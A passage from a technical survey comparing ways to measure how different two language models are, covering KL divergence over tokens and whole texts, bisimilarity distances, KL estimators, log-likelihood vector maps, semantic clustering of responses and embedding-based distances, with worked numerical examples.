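The students had similar label accuracy, but those trained on logits had final vectors much closer to a linear transformation of the teacher's. Absolute differences gave similar correlations.

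On the bird images, a linear classifier that predicted an attribute such as crest colour from the final vectors was right 92% of the time with the teacher's vectors and 72% with those of students trained on squared logit differences. With the KL students' vectors it was right only 6% of the time, barely above the 3% expected from guessing. A company that relied on such a classifier to monitor the teacher could find that it no longer worked after switching to a KL-trained student, even though the student's labels were just as accurate.

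The experiments don't isolate the effect described by the theory, which concerns models with a small KL. On the synthetic points and the bird images, students trained on logits ended up with a lower KL from the teacher than students trained to minimise KL. Some of the difference in their vectors may therefore arise because KL training worked less well, rather than because KL gives little weight to unlikely labels. Comparing students at the same KL would separate the two explanations.

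Logit distance can also be large when two models behave almost identically. Suppose 90,000 unlikely tokens share a total probability of 0.0001, and each of their logits moves up or down by 1 at random. The logit distance is about √90,000 = 300, but the total variation is below 0.0002, so a user would almost never see a difference. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that a student trained on logits may learn this kind of noise. Logit distance suits a developer who wants to reuse tools built on a model's final vectors, but KL or total variation is better for someone who cares about what the model writes.

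## Comparing whole texts and judging what counts as a large difference

People read whole responses, and a difference too small to notice at one token can become obvious over two thousand. KL extends easily to whole texts, because the KL between two models' distributions over them is the sum of their expected next-token KLs.

### Adding up the tokens

Let p(y) and q(y) be the probabilities that two models give to a text y. The KL over whole texts has the same formula as before, except that the sum runs over every possible text instead of every token. Both probabilities are products of token probabilities, so the log ratio ln[p(y)/q(y)] is a sum with one term per token, including the token that ends the text. Averaging each term over the texts that p writes gives the chain rule:

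KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) × KL(p(·|s)‖q(·|s)).

This sum runs over every possible opening s of a text. The weight p(s) is the chance that a text generated by p begins with s, and the other factor is the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions after s. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, use this identity and credit it to Malagutti and colleagues.

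Suppose every text has two tokens. For the first token, p gives A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and q gives them 0.6 and 0.4, so the KL is 0.226 nats. After A, the models give identical probabilities for the second token, and after B their KL is 1 nat. The KL over whole texts is 0.226 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.326 nats. The difference after B adds only 0.1 nats because p gives B a probability of 0.1.

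Teacher forcing on a corpus such as Wikipedia averages the same next-token KLs but weights each opening by how often it occurs in that corpus. This average matches the whole-text KL per token only if the texts are sampled from p.

Now suppose that texts have 2,000 independent tokens, each with a KL of 0.001 nats. Total variation at one token is at most √(0.001/2), or about 0.022, so the best possible guesser who sees one token names the right model at most 51% of the time. For the whole text we can use a normal approximation:

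- The total KL is 2,000 × 0.001 = 2 nats.
- Let L be the log ratio ln[p(y)/q(y)] for the whole text. When two distributions are close, the variance of their log ratio is about twice their KL. If p wrote the text, L therefore has a mean of 2 and a variance of 4. If q wrote it, the mean is −2 and the variance is again 4.
- The best guesser names p whenever L is positive. With a standard deviation of 2, L is positive in 84% of texts by p and 16% of texts by q.
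- Total variation is the gap between these, about 0.68.

The same calculation gives the other rows of the table.

| Tokens | Total KL (nats) | Total variation | Best guesser is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | at most 0.022 | at most 51% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 59% |
| 500 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 69% |
| 2,000 | 2 | 0.68 | 84% |
| 8,000 | 8 | 0.95 | 98% |

So almost any consistent difference becomes detectable if the text is long enough, and a whole-text distance is hard to interpret unless you know the text's length. A detectable difference may also be unimportant. The guesser in this example knows both models' exact probabilities, but a human reader might see no difference.

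The total KL doesn't determine the total variation either. Suppose the models differ only in that p adds a certain warning to 10% of its texts and q adds it to fewer than one in ten billion. The KL is again about 2 nats, but the total variation is only 0.1, because 90% of the texts show no difference. The normal approximation doesn't apply here because it requires many small differences spread over the text.

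### Distances for systems that keep running

Computer scientists dealt with accumulation long before language models, because many of the probabilistic systems they study never stop. They often describe such a system as a labelled Markov chain, a set of states that each have a visible label and fixed probabilities of moving to other states. For a language model, the state would be the text so far, and the label would be the latest token.

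Two states are bisimilar if they have the same label and the same probability of moving into each group of mutually bisimilar states. Bisimilarity either holds or doesn't, so researchers also use a distance between 0 and 1. Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2026) define this distance recursively in *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance*. If two states have different labels, their distance is 1. Otherwise, it is the smallest average distance between their successors that any pairing of the two systems' moves can give. The distance equals the lowest probability, over all ways of pairing the moves, that the two systems ever show different labels when run side by side.

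The distance is zero exactly when the states are bisimilar. Two distinct states can behave alike, so it is a pseudometric.

The bisimilarity distance is also stricter than total variation over whole texts, because the pairing has to work step by step. If total variation is 0.02 at each of 2,000 independent tokens, even the best step-by-step pairing matches every token with probability 0.98^2000, which is practically zero. The bisimilarity distance is then almost 1, although someone guessing which model wrote one complete text would still sometimes be wrong.

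For systems that never stop, this distance can jump. Suppose one system prints "a" forever, and another prints "a" but has a chance e at each step of switching to "b". If e is zero, the distance d is zero. If e is positive, d has to satisfy

d = e × 1 + (1 − e) × d,

and the only solution is d = 1. It makes no difference whether e is a half or one in a billion, because the "b" will come eventually. Fatmi and colleagues give an example with two pairs of states that both start at a distance of 0.05. As a transition probability changes slightly, one distance grows in proportion and the other jumps straight to 1.

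They prove exactly when such jumps occur. A distance d cannot jump this way if the two systems can run side by side so that they reach the same state with probability 1 − d. Reaching two separate states that behave alike is not enough, because a tiny change could make those states behave differently.

Because chatbots normally end their responses, a small difference per token doesn't always push the distance between whole texts to its maximum of 1. Suppose that at each step the two models' outputs first differ with probability e, both stop with probability h, and otherwise they continue. The distance is then e/(e + h), which falls smoothly to zero as e does. But if responses average 2,000 tokens (h = 0.0005), a mismatch rate of only 0.001 per token gives a distance of 0.67.

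Discounting also removes the jump, by making later steps count for less. *Approximating a Behavioural Pseudometric without Discount for Probabilistic Systems* (van Breugel, Sharma and Worrell, 2008) describes a family of distances that Desharnais and colleagues introduced, with a discount factor c between 0 and 1. A difference that takes n steps to show up can add at most c^n to the distance. In the example with "a" and "b", a factor of 0.99 gives a distance of 0.09 when e is 0.001 and 0.01 when e is 0.0001. The discounted distance is still zero exactly when two states are bisimilar.

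However, discounting gives almost no weight to differences that appear late in a text. With a factor of 0.99, a difference that first appears after 1,000 tokens adds at most 0.00004. Discounting would be a bad choice for models that reason at length before answering, because the user may want only the last line.

Nobody could compute these distances exactly for a real language model. The largest chain in Fatmi and colleagues' reported tests had 173 states, and a language model can reach more states than that with its first token. Practical comparisons therefore mostly use KL and divide it by the text's length so that every part counts equally.

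### Estimating the KL from samples

The chain rule sums over every possible opening, so nobody can compute it exactly for a language model either. Instead, researchers sample M texts from p and average the results. Amini and colleagues compare several ways of doing this.

The plain estimator averages the log ratio over the sampled texts:

(1/M) Σ ln[p(y)/q(y)].

The average log ratio over M sampled texts is an unbiased estimate of KL, meaning that it is correct on average, and its variance is the variance of the log ratio divided by M. But an estimate from a single text can be far off. In the example with 2,000 tokens, the log ratio has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, so 16% of texts give a negative value even though KL can't be negative.

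A second method adds a control variate, a quantity whose average is known and which tends to move in the opposite direction:

(1/M) Σ { ln[p(y)/q(y)] + α × [q(y)/p(y) − 1] }.

The term in square brackets averages zero, so the estimator remains unbiased for any α. Schulman suggested α = 1 in 2020, and many reinforcement learning programs use this version because the estimate can never be negative. The best α reduces the variance by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between the two terms, but α = 1 is not guaranteed to reduce it at all.

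The correction works well for single tokens but badly for long texts. In the running example, under the normal approximation, α = 1 cuts the standard deviation at one token from 0.045 to 0.0014. For the whole text, the ratio q(y)/p(y) is usually below 1 but occasionally very large, so α = 1 raises the standard deviation from 2 to 7. The best α for the whole text is about 0.07, which lowers the variance by only 7%.

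Amini and colleagues propose a third method, which they call Rao-Blackwellized after a standard technique in statistics. It samples texts from p as before, but at each position it computes the exact KL between the two next-token distributions:

(1/M) Σ Σ KL(p(·|s)‖q(·|s)),

where the inner sum runs over every opening s of a sampled text. The plain estimator looks only at the token that p happened to pick, whereas this one takes account of every token that p might have picked. It is unbiased and never negative, and its variance is never higher than that of the plain estimator. In the example with independent tokens, a single text would give exactly 2 nats. The extra computation is small, since both models produce their full next-token distributions anyway.

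To test the estimators, they took a GPT-2 model trained on film reviews and preference-tuned it to write more positive ones. They then estimated the KL between the tuned model (p) and the original (q) on 512 prompts, with 4,000 sampled texts per prompt. The table shows the results in nats, averaged over prompts.

| Estimator | Mean | Standard deviation, 1 text per prompt | Standard deviation, 10 texts per prompt |
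|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6.76 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Control variate, best α | 6.76 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Control variate, α = 1 | 6.28 | 2.54 | 0.79 |
| Rao-Blackwellized | 6.76 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

The Rao-Blackwellized estimator roughly halved the variance, about the same reduction as doubling the number of texts would give. The version with α = 1 did far worse than plain sampling. Its estimates were also too low, which Amini and colleagues attribute to numerical instability. The problem arose mainly with neutral and negative prompts, where the tuned model occasionally wrote a negative review to which the original model assigned a much higher probability, so the ratio q(y)/p(y) became huge.

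### Log-likelihood vectors

Sampling has two disadvantages when there are many models. Every model has to score the texts written by every other model, and the chain rule only works token by token if the models use the same tokens. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) avoids both by having every model score the same fixed list of texts.

The log-likelihood of a text is the log of the probability that a model gives it. A model's log-likelihood vector lists this value for each of the N texts. Suppose there are two models and four texts.

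| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihoods, model A | −100 | −120 | −90 | −110 |
| Log-likelihoods, model B | −102 | −120 | −93 | −109 |
| A minus its own mean (−105) | 5 | −15 | 15 | −5 |
| B minus its own mean (−106) | 4 | −14 | 13 | −3 |
| A after also subtracting each text's mean | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| B after also subtracting each text's mean | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |

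The two subtractions are called double centring. The first removes how well each model predicts the texts overall, and the second removes how predictable each text is for all the models. The last two rows are the models' coordinates, and the KL between the models is approximately

KL ≈ (squared Euclidean distance between the coordinates) / 2N.

Here the coordinates differ by 1, −1, 2 and −2, so the squared distance is 10 and the KL is about 10/8 = 1.25 nats. The second subtraction shifts both models equally, so it doesn't change this result, but it makes the coordinates easier to interpret.

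When two models assign similar probabilities to whole texts, the KL between them is about half the variance of the difference in log-likelihood. This is the same rule that gave KL as half the variance of the logit changes, with whole texts in place of tokens. Let D be ln[p(y)/q(y)], with averages taken over texts drawn from p. The probabilities q(y) = p(y) × exp(−D) must add up to 1, so the average of exp(−D) is 1. If D is small, exp(−D) is about 1 − D + D²/2, so the average of D, which is the KL, must be about half the average of D². The square of the mean of D is then negligible, so the average of D² is nearly the variance.

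The argument assumes that the texts were sampled from p. If they came from another source, it has to assume that both models are close to that source's distribution. The estimate is also symmetric, although KL isn't. Two models get a distance of zero if one gives every listed text exactly a tenth of the probability that the other does, so this too is a pseudometric.

The map can include models with different tokenisers because each model gives a whole text one log-likelihood, however it splits the text into tokens. KL per token would make no sense for two models that split text differently, so the paper divides by the length in bytes. Its 10,000 texts average 972 bytes and come from the Pile, a large public collection of web pages, code, papers and other writing. A KL of 1,000 nats over a text of average length is 1.03 nats, or 1.48 bits, per byte.

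The paper scored 1,018 models, which gives more than half a million pairs, but each model needed only one run over the texts. A run took about ten minutes on one graphics processor for a model with 7 billion parameters. Models from the same family were close together. A regression on the coordinates predicted average benchmark scores with a correlation of 0.976, although having closely related models in both the training and test groups may have made that easier.

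The evidence for the KL approximation itself is weaker. For 287 models with the same tokeniser, the squared distances correlated at 0.904 with a token-level estimate of KL. That estimate is also an approximation and, according to the paper, is probably too high. A correlation also doesn't show whether the distances are too large by a constant factor.

### Scoring responses to prompts

A chatbot's users care about its responses to prompts rather than the probability it assigns to a passage from the Pile. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) therefore uses a fixed list of prompts with responses and records the log probability each model assigns to each response given its prompt. Half the variance of the difference between two models' log probabilities then approximates the KL divergence between their response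 distributions, averaged over prompts. The paper maps 552 models this way.

Changing the prompt also moves a model on this map. Oyama and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the prompts, or repeated each prompt, and found that the models shifted in consistent directions. Doing both moved them by roughly the sum of the two shifts. One could use the map to check whether switching models changes the response distribution more than rewording the prompt does.

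They also subtract the log probability of the response without its prompt, to measure how much the prompt raises it. The two quantities can move in opposite directions. Preference tuning of one Tulu 3 model lowered the log probability of the responses in the Tulu 3 training data by 24 nats on average, but slightly increased the prompt's effect, from 97.3 to 99.6 nats.

The responses are fixed, so the comparison has no sampling noise. But neither model wrote them, so the method can miss differences that appear only in what the models write themselves.

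### A scale in bits per byte

A KL of 0.4 bits per byte means little unless we know the KL between other pairs of models. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) measures KL for many kinds of pair, using the same 10,000 texts. Its comparisons within pretraining use the Pythia models, which have public checkpoints (copies saved throughout training).

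| Pair of models | Median KL (bits per byte) | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, last 50,000 steps | 0.011 | 0.014 |
| Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, first 50,000 steps | 0.067 | 0.078 |
| Same training from different random seeds | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Base model and fine-tuned model | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| Original and 8-bit copy | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 0.48 | 0.61 |
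| Original and 4-bit copy | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| Random pair of the same type | 0.95 | 2.8 |
| Random pair of any type | 2.2 | 5.3 |

For reference, they estimate that the texts contain about 0.71 bits of information per byte. The median effect of fine-tuning is over half of that. But it is less than half the median distance between two randomly chosen models of the same type, such as two Llama-3 models, and less than a fifth of the median distance between randomly chosen models of any type.

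For fine-tuning, the mean is nearly four times the median, so a few of the 66 pairs must be very far apart. The differences between model sizes also vary widely, from 0.15 between the Pythia models with 1 and 1.4 billion parameters to 1.7 between those with 410 million and 6.9 billion.

Unlike a base model and its fine-tuned version, models trained from different random seeds have unrelated internal coordinates, yet their outputs differ by only 0.12, compared with 0.40 for the typical fine-tuned model and its base. The comparison is rough because the seeds were all versions of one small model, scored on the kind of text they were trained on. Kishino and colleagues also left out two seeds whose training had gone wrong, resulting in much larger KLs.

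All these numbers depend on the texts used. When the researchers drew another 10,000 texts from the Pile, the KLs between Pythia checkpoints had a correlation of 0.99 with the original ones, so the choice of sample from the Pile hardly matters. They did not test other kinds of text. The Pile is a natural choice for comparing base models, but it contains little that resembles a conversation with a chatbot, and the measured effect of fine-tuning might be much larger on such conversations.

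### Why quantisation scores as high as fine-tuning

Developers intend 8-bit copies to behave the same as their originals, so it is odd that the copies are as far from the originals as fine-tuned models are. At about four bytes per token, 0.44 bits per byte is 1.2 nats per token. That is hard to reconcile with *Chinese Decision*, where the 8-bit copies made the same top choice as their originals about 99% of the time. It is also odd that the 4-bit copies score only slightly higher than the 8-bit ones, since their rounding is much coarser.

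Kishino and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Quantisation shifted related models in nearly the same direction on the map, with average cosine similarities of 0.98 among Llama-2 models and 0.96 among Mistral models, compared with 0.67 for models picked regardless of family. They conclude that quantisation is a structured change rather than random noise, but this doesn't explain why the change is so large.

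The approximation itself may be responsible, because it greatly overestimates the KL when a small loss falls unevenly on different texts. Suppose a copy predicts code slightly worse than the original, losing 0.2 nats per token, and predicts everything else equally well. If half the texts are code and each text has 243 tokens, the log-likelihood falls by 49 nats on each code text and stays the same on the rest. If the original model's own texts have the same mix, the true KL is the average loss, about 24 nats. But the standard deviation is also 24 nats, so the approximation, which is half the variance, gives about 300 nats (0.44 bits per byte), 12 times the true value.

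Within a text, the errors at different tokens are all in the same direction, so the variance grows with the square of the text's length. It would grow in proportion to the KL only if the errors were independent.

This is only a possible explanation, and differences in software or a few unstable texts could also contribute. In the Pythia comparisons, Kishino and colleagues had to remove 300 texts whose log-likelihoods jumped between checkpoints, the worst of which was a meaningless string of repeated symbols. Researchers could check by computing the exact next-token KLs for some of the quantised models, or by scoring an unaltered model twice with different software, as Kübler and colleagues did for benchmark answers.

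Fine-tuning can also help with some kinds of text and hurt with others, so its 0.40 may be inflated in the same way. The scale is probably more reliable for ranking similar pairs than for comparing different kinds of change. To judge whether a fine-tuned model has changed a lot, a developer would do better to also measure a few reference pairs on the same texts, such as two training runs with different seeds.

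### Weights that drift while outputs stay put

Kishino and colleagues also compared how fast a model's weights and outputs move late in pretraining. They took the Pythia checkpoints from step 120,000 to step 130,000 and measured how far each had moved from the first one. In both cases the squared distance grew roughly as a power of the number of steps:

squared distance ∝ (steps)^c.

For the weights, the exponent c was between 0.83 and 1.1 in the five model sizes. A random walk would give an exponent of 1. For the log-likelihood vectors, whose squared distance approximates KL divergence, c was only 0.15 to 0.33.

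Between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, the squared distance becomes ten times as large with an exponent of 1, but only 1.6 times as large with an exponent of 0.2. So the weights kept moving away from their starting point, while the outputs changed a little between any two checkpoints but hardly moved further away over time.

The researchers suggest that this happens because many different sets of weights produce the same outputs, for example when two hidden units swap places. The random walk may mostly follow directions that barely change the outputs.

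The finding covers one family of models, with checkpoints at least 1,000 steps apart, and the test texts came from the collection the models were trained on. Outputs on unfamiliar text might be less stable. But anyone who judged these checkpoints by the distance between their weights would conclude that the model was still changing steadily, when its predictions on this text had almost stopped changing.

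## Comparing what responses mean

When asked for the capital of France, one model might always answer "It's Paris." and another "The capital of France is Paris." The two models never write the same text, so the total variation between them is 1 and the KL divergence is infinite, yet a user learns the same thing from both. Two responses can also have opposite meanings when the measured difference is small. For example, two models might agree on every token of a 200-token safety notice, except that one puts "not" before "safe to mix with bleach". Even if the total variation is 1 at that position, the mean over the notice is only 0.005.

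To measure differences in meaning, researchers have to decide which responses mean the same thing. They do this either by sorting responses into groups or by turning each response into a vector and measuring the distances between the vectors.

### Semantic clusters

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Rex is a poodle" entails "Rex is a dog", but not the other way round. Kuhn and colleagues count two responses as equivalent if each entails the other, as McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*. A group of equivalent responses is a semantic cluster.

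Kuhn and colleagues used clusters to measure how uncertain a single model is, but they also work for comparing two models:

1. Sample several responses from each model to the same prompt.
2. Pool the responses and have a judge, usually another language model, sort them into clusters.
3. Calculate the share of each model's responses that falls in each cluster.
4. Calculate the total variation between the two sets of shares.

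Suppose two models each answer the same question ten times. Seven of the first model's answers mean "yes" and three mean "no", while four of the second model's answers mean "yes" and six mean "no". The total variation distance between these two distributions of meanings is ½(|0.7 − 0.4| + |0.3 − 0.6|) = 0.3, regardless of how the models phrased their answers.

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*. They fine-tuned models to add phrases such as "it is very likely that", matched to how consistently the model gave an answer, and wanted the answers themselves to stay the same. To check this for a model with 13 billion parameters, they compared 20 sampled responses per question from the original with 20 from the fine-tuned version. They also compared two samples from the original to see how much difference chance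 alone produces.

The fine-tuned versions differed from the original only a little more than the original differed from itself. A version that hedged in a separate sentence at the end changed the answers less than asking the original model to express its uncertainty did.

To validate the clusters, Eikema and colleagues sorted the responses to ten questions by hand. The Rand index, which is the share of response pairs that both sortings group together or both keep apart, was 0.96. But most pairs belong apart, so two sortings can agree on many of them by chance. The adjusted Rand index, which corrects for this, was only 0.48.

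A made-up case shows how both numbers can be true. Forty responses form 780 pairs. Suppose people group 30 pairs together and the judge also groups 30, but only 15 pairs are in both sets. They disagree about 30 pairs, so the Rand index is 750/780 = 0.96, although the judge missed half of the matches people found. The adjusted index is 0.48. The adjusted figure suggests that the agreement was moderate, although Eikema and colleagues describe it as high, and ten questions are too few to be sure.

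### How many responses to sample

Two samples from one model rarely match exactly. If a model says "yes" half the time, the total variation between two samples of 10 responses averages 0.18 and is at least 0.3 in 26% of cases. The 0.3 in the example above is therefore weak evidence of a difference if it comes from one prompt. With 20 responses in each sample, the average falls to 0.13.

The problem is worse for open-ended prompts. If a model chooses among 100 equally likely meanings, two samples of 20 responses from it have an average total variation of about 0.83. Using more prompts doesn't remove this bias, because total variation can't be negative, so chance differences don't cancel. Interpreting the result therefore requires comparing a model with itself, as Eikema and colleagues did.

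Small samples bias semantic entropy in the opposite direction. Semantic entropy measures how widely a model's responses spread over meanings, and a small sample misses some of the meanings. McCabe and colleagues correct for this with a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't seen. If f of the n responses have a meaning that appears only once, the estimated coverage is 1 − f/n. For example, if 10 responses have 5 meanings and 3 of those meanings appear only once, the coverage is 0.7, which suggests 5/0.7 ≈ 7 meanings in total.

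They combined this with an estimate based on entailment scores and tested it on five models and four sets of questions, using the entropy calculated from 100 responses as the target. With 10 responses, the corrected estimate had a lower mean squared error than the uncorrected one in all 20 combinations of model and question set. For one model on biomedical questions, the error fell from 1.64 to 0.78. The correction can't be applied directly to total variation, but a large number of meanings seen only once is a sign that either measure needs more responses.

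### Errors by the judge

For the judge, many researchers use an entailment classifier, a small model trained on pairs of sentences written by people. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) argue in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* that these classifiers and the usual alternatives are poorly suited to this task. They tested 1,000 examples of each kind of pair in the table.

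| Pair of answers | Same answer? | Method | Mean similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers of very different lengths | Yes | Entailment classifier | 0.29 |
| A full sentence and just the name | Yes | Entailment classifier | 0.27 |
| A correct answer and a copy with the key fact changed | No | Sentence encoder | 0.91 |
| Contradictory answers with the same ending | No | Hidden vectors of a language model | 0.87 |

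The methods use different scales, so 0.29 from a classifier isn't directly comparable to 0.91 from an encoder. But the classifier tends to separate answers that agree, while the other two methods give high scores to answers that contradict each other.

Differences in answer length could badly distort a comparison of a model with its fine-tuned version. If fine-tuning makes the answers longer, an entailment classifier may put the long and short versions of one answer in different clusters, and the change of style will then increase the total variation as if the meaning had changed.

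Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder to read each answer together with its question. The training moved pairs of correct answers closer together and pushed apart correct and incorrect answers to the same question. Using this encoder in existing methods for spotting wrong answers improved them in 120 of 126 settings. Hoche and colleagues didn't test the encoder on comparisons between models. The training also assumes that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing, which is false for a request such as "Name a city in France".

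Even a careful judge can produce inconsistent clusters, because two responses that each match a third don't always match each other. A judge might match "around 1990" with both "the late 1980s" and "the early 1990s", but not match those two with each other. Eikema and colleagues compared each new response with one randomly chosen member of each existing cluster, so in such cases the clusters could depend on the order of the responses and on which members were chosen.

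### How finely to divide meanings

Eikema and colleagues gave their judge two sets of instructions, both of which used "Honolulu" and "Hawaii" as example answers to the question of where Barack Obama was born. They told the judge that these answers were not equivalent in the instructions for building clusters, and that they did not contradict each other in the instructions for measuring the model's confidence.

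The total variation between two models can depend on how their responses are clustered. If one model always outputs "Honolulu" and another outputs "Honolulu" and "Hawaii" equally often, the total variation is 0.5 when the two answers are in separate clusters and 0 when they share one. Merging clusters never raises the total variation, for the same reason that merging tokens into answers doesn't.

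Clustering responses that don't contradict each other wouldn't work. If the question is who the top scorer was, "Please use a search engine" contradicts neither "David Beckham" nor "Wayne Rooney", so it would belong in a cluster with both, even though those two answers contradict each other.

The judge also had instructions to ignore expressions of uncertainty when clustering answers, so "I doubt she married Bill Clinton" and "Bill Clinton" counted as the same answer. This suited a study of whether the underlying answers had changed, but the fine-tuning was meant to change how the model hedged. After fine-tuning, the score for how well the model's stated confidence matched its consistency rose from 0.52 to 0.78, where 0.5 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. A user would notice this change, but the cluster measure excludes it.

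Another simplification is to keep only each model's most common meaning. In *Propaganda AI*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) gave five models 360 prompts on sensitive topics and sampled six responses to each. They clustered each model's responses by entailment and compared the answers from the largest clusters, looking for models that were very consistent but disagreed with most of the others. They found such cases in 9 of 12 topics. This is reasonable for finding strong, stable disagreements, but it would miss a model that went from giving an answer every time to giving it two thirds of the time.

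### Distances between embedded responses

Embedding methods use an encoder to turn each response into one vector, so they don't need clusters. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* applies this approach to 32 models from six families, including GPT, Claude and Llama. Each model gave one response to each of 10,000 prompts from 13 public benchmarks. An encoder with 8 billion parameters computed a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token in a response, and the average of these vectors was the response's vector.

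The simplest measure is the mean Euclidean distance between two models' responses to the same prompt. It ranged from 6.8 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini to well over 80 for pairs that included GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. For 21 of the 32 models, the nearest other model belonged to the same family, compared with about five expected by chance.

The Gromov–Wasserstein discrepancy compares the distances among one model's responses with the distances among the other's, rather than comparing the two models' vectors directly. The calculation builds a table for each model of the cosine distances between its own responses, then finds the matching between the two models' responses that makes the tables agree best. The discrepancy is the squared difference that remains. Because the calculation takes a lot of compute, the study used only 256 prompts. The nearest neighbour was from the same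 family for 14 models, and the rank correlation with the mean distance was 0.77.

The Gromov–Wasserstein discrepancy ignores which response answers which prompt. It would be zero if one model gave the same set of responses as another but to the wrong questions, or if one said "yes" wherever the other said "no" and vice versa. It may be useful for studying how models organise their responses, but it would be a poor test of whether one model can replace another.

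Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two collections of vectors. It uses a kernel, a function that gives identical vectors a similarity of 1 and distant vectors a similarity near 0. The squared MMD is

MMD² = (mean similarity within A) + (mean similarity within B) − 2 × (mean similarity between A and B).

If the collections are the same, the terms cancel and the result is zero. In this study, each collection consisted of the token vectors from one response, so MMD compared two texts in more detail than is possible with their average vectors alone. The results had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the mean distance, and 28 of the 32 models had the same nearest neighbour under both measures.

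The study repeated the mean-distance analysis with three other encoders, the smallest with 110 million parameters, to check whether the results depended on the encoder. The new distances had rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.93 with the original ones. Depending on the encoder, 19 to 22 models had a nearest neighbour from their own family, and GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-72B were the outliers with all four. Because these included encoders from other developers, Qwen2.5-72B's position probably isn't a result of using a Qwen encoder for the original vectors.

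### A model's distance from itself

A mean distance based on one response per prompt also includes the random variation in each model's responses. Suppose every response means either "yes" or "no", and the vectors for these are one unit apart. If 70% of model A's responses mean "yes", two independent responses from it differ with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, so its mean distance from itself is 0.42 rather than zero.

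Energy distance corrects for this by subtracting each model's distance from itself:

energy distance = 2 × (mean distance between A and B) − (mean distance within A) − (mean distance within B).

The table compares model A with itself, with a model B that says "yes" 40% of the time, and with a model C that always says "yes".

| Pair | Mean distance | Energy distance |
|---|---|---|
| A and A | 0.42 | 0 |
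| A and B | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| A and C | 0.30 | 0.18 |

By mean distance, A is closer to C than to itself, because C always gives A's more common answer, whereas A's own responses vary. The energy distance from A to itself is zero, and the energy distances from A to B and from A to C are equal, because both B and C differ from A by 30 percentage points.

With Euclidean distance, energy distance is zero only if the two distributions of vectors are identical. MMD involves the same kind of subtraction when each collection holds many responses to one prompt. If the kernel similarity of "yes" and "no" is zero, MMD² is also 0.18 for A and B.

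The correction requires at least two responses per prompt from each model, and the within-model averages should exclude pairs that match a response with itself. In the earlier samples, with 7 and 4 "yes" answers out of 10, 21 of the 45 pairs differ in the first sample and 24 in the second. The estimate is then 2 × 0.54 − 0.467 − 0.533 = 0.08, down from 0.18. The lower figure accounts for the difference that chance would produce in such small samples.

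This affects one result from the comparison of 32 models. Newer models were closer to models from other families, with a correlation of −0.52 between release date and mean distance. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* interprets this as a sign that models are becoming more alike, and acknowledges that the distances include random variation. Because the study used one response per prompt, it can't rule out that newer models give more consistent answers, which would also reduce the mean distance.

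Energy distance doesn't separate meaning from wording. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026) shows that an average distance between responses is the sum of two parts. One comes from pairs in the same semantic cluster and mainly reflects wording, and the other comes from pairs in different clusters. If two models give the same answer in different styles, their energy distance will still be positive unless the encoder ignores style completely.

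### Whether the encoder brings back the old problem

An encoder is a language model or close to one, and it usually represents a response by averaging its hidden vectors. The distance between two embedded responses is therefore also a distance between hidden vectors, but those of a third model.

Comparing responses avoids some of the earlier problems. Both responses pass through the same encoder, so their vectors have the same width and coordinates. Each response also reflects the effects of its model's upper layers, so it no longer matters that fine-tuning may have changed those layers.

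But the distance still depends most on whatever the encoder represents strongly, which may not be what a user cares about. In a comparison of two models, thousands of small differences in style could outweigh a few changed facts that the encoder represents only weakly.

Changing the encoder is a useful check, but encoders trained in similar ways could miss the same differences. The three alternative encoders agreed with one another almost perfectly (0.99), which shows that their rankings are stable but not that they detect factual errors. A better check would be to embed pairs of responses whose relation is known, including paraphrases and pairs that differ by a single "not", and see which are farther apart.

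Embedding distances reflect some of the same differences as output probabilities. Oyama and colleagues sampled ten responses per prompt from eight models and found that pairs of models with a larger embedding distance tended to have a larger KL divergence, estimated from log-likelihood vectors. This correlation doesn't show which measure is right when the two differ.

### Meaning as a distribution over continuations

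*Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models* (Liu, Trager and colleagues, 2023) defines the meaning of a text for a model as the scores the model gives to every possible continuation. Two texts mean the same to the model if it gives every continuation the same score after both. This definition needs neither a judge nor an encoder. It comes from an older view in linguistics and philosophy that the meaning of an expression lies in how people use it.

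The score of a continuation is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. Suppose a two-token continuation has probabilities 0.5 and 0.2 after one text, and 0.1 and 0.1 after another. The scores are √0.1 ≈ 0.316 and √0.01 = 0.1, and their natural logarithms differ by 1.15. Liu and colleagues measure the distance between two texts by sampling 20 continuations of each, up to 20 tokens long, and averaging the absolute difference in log score over all 40.

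They tested the definition on seven collections of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. With the 7-billion-parameter Falcon model, the average rank correlation with human ratings was 0.66. Comparing only next-token predictions gave 0.22, probably because words such as "The" are likely to follow almost any sentence. The best alternative they tried on the same model, which used the probability of one sentence given the other, reached 0.48. But an encoder trained to compare sentences reached 0.76.

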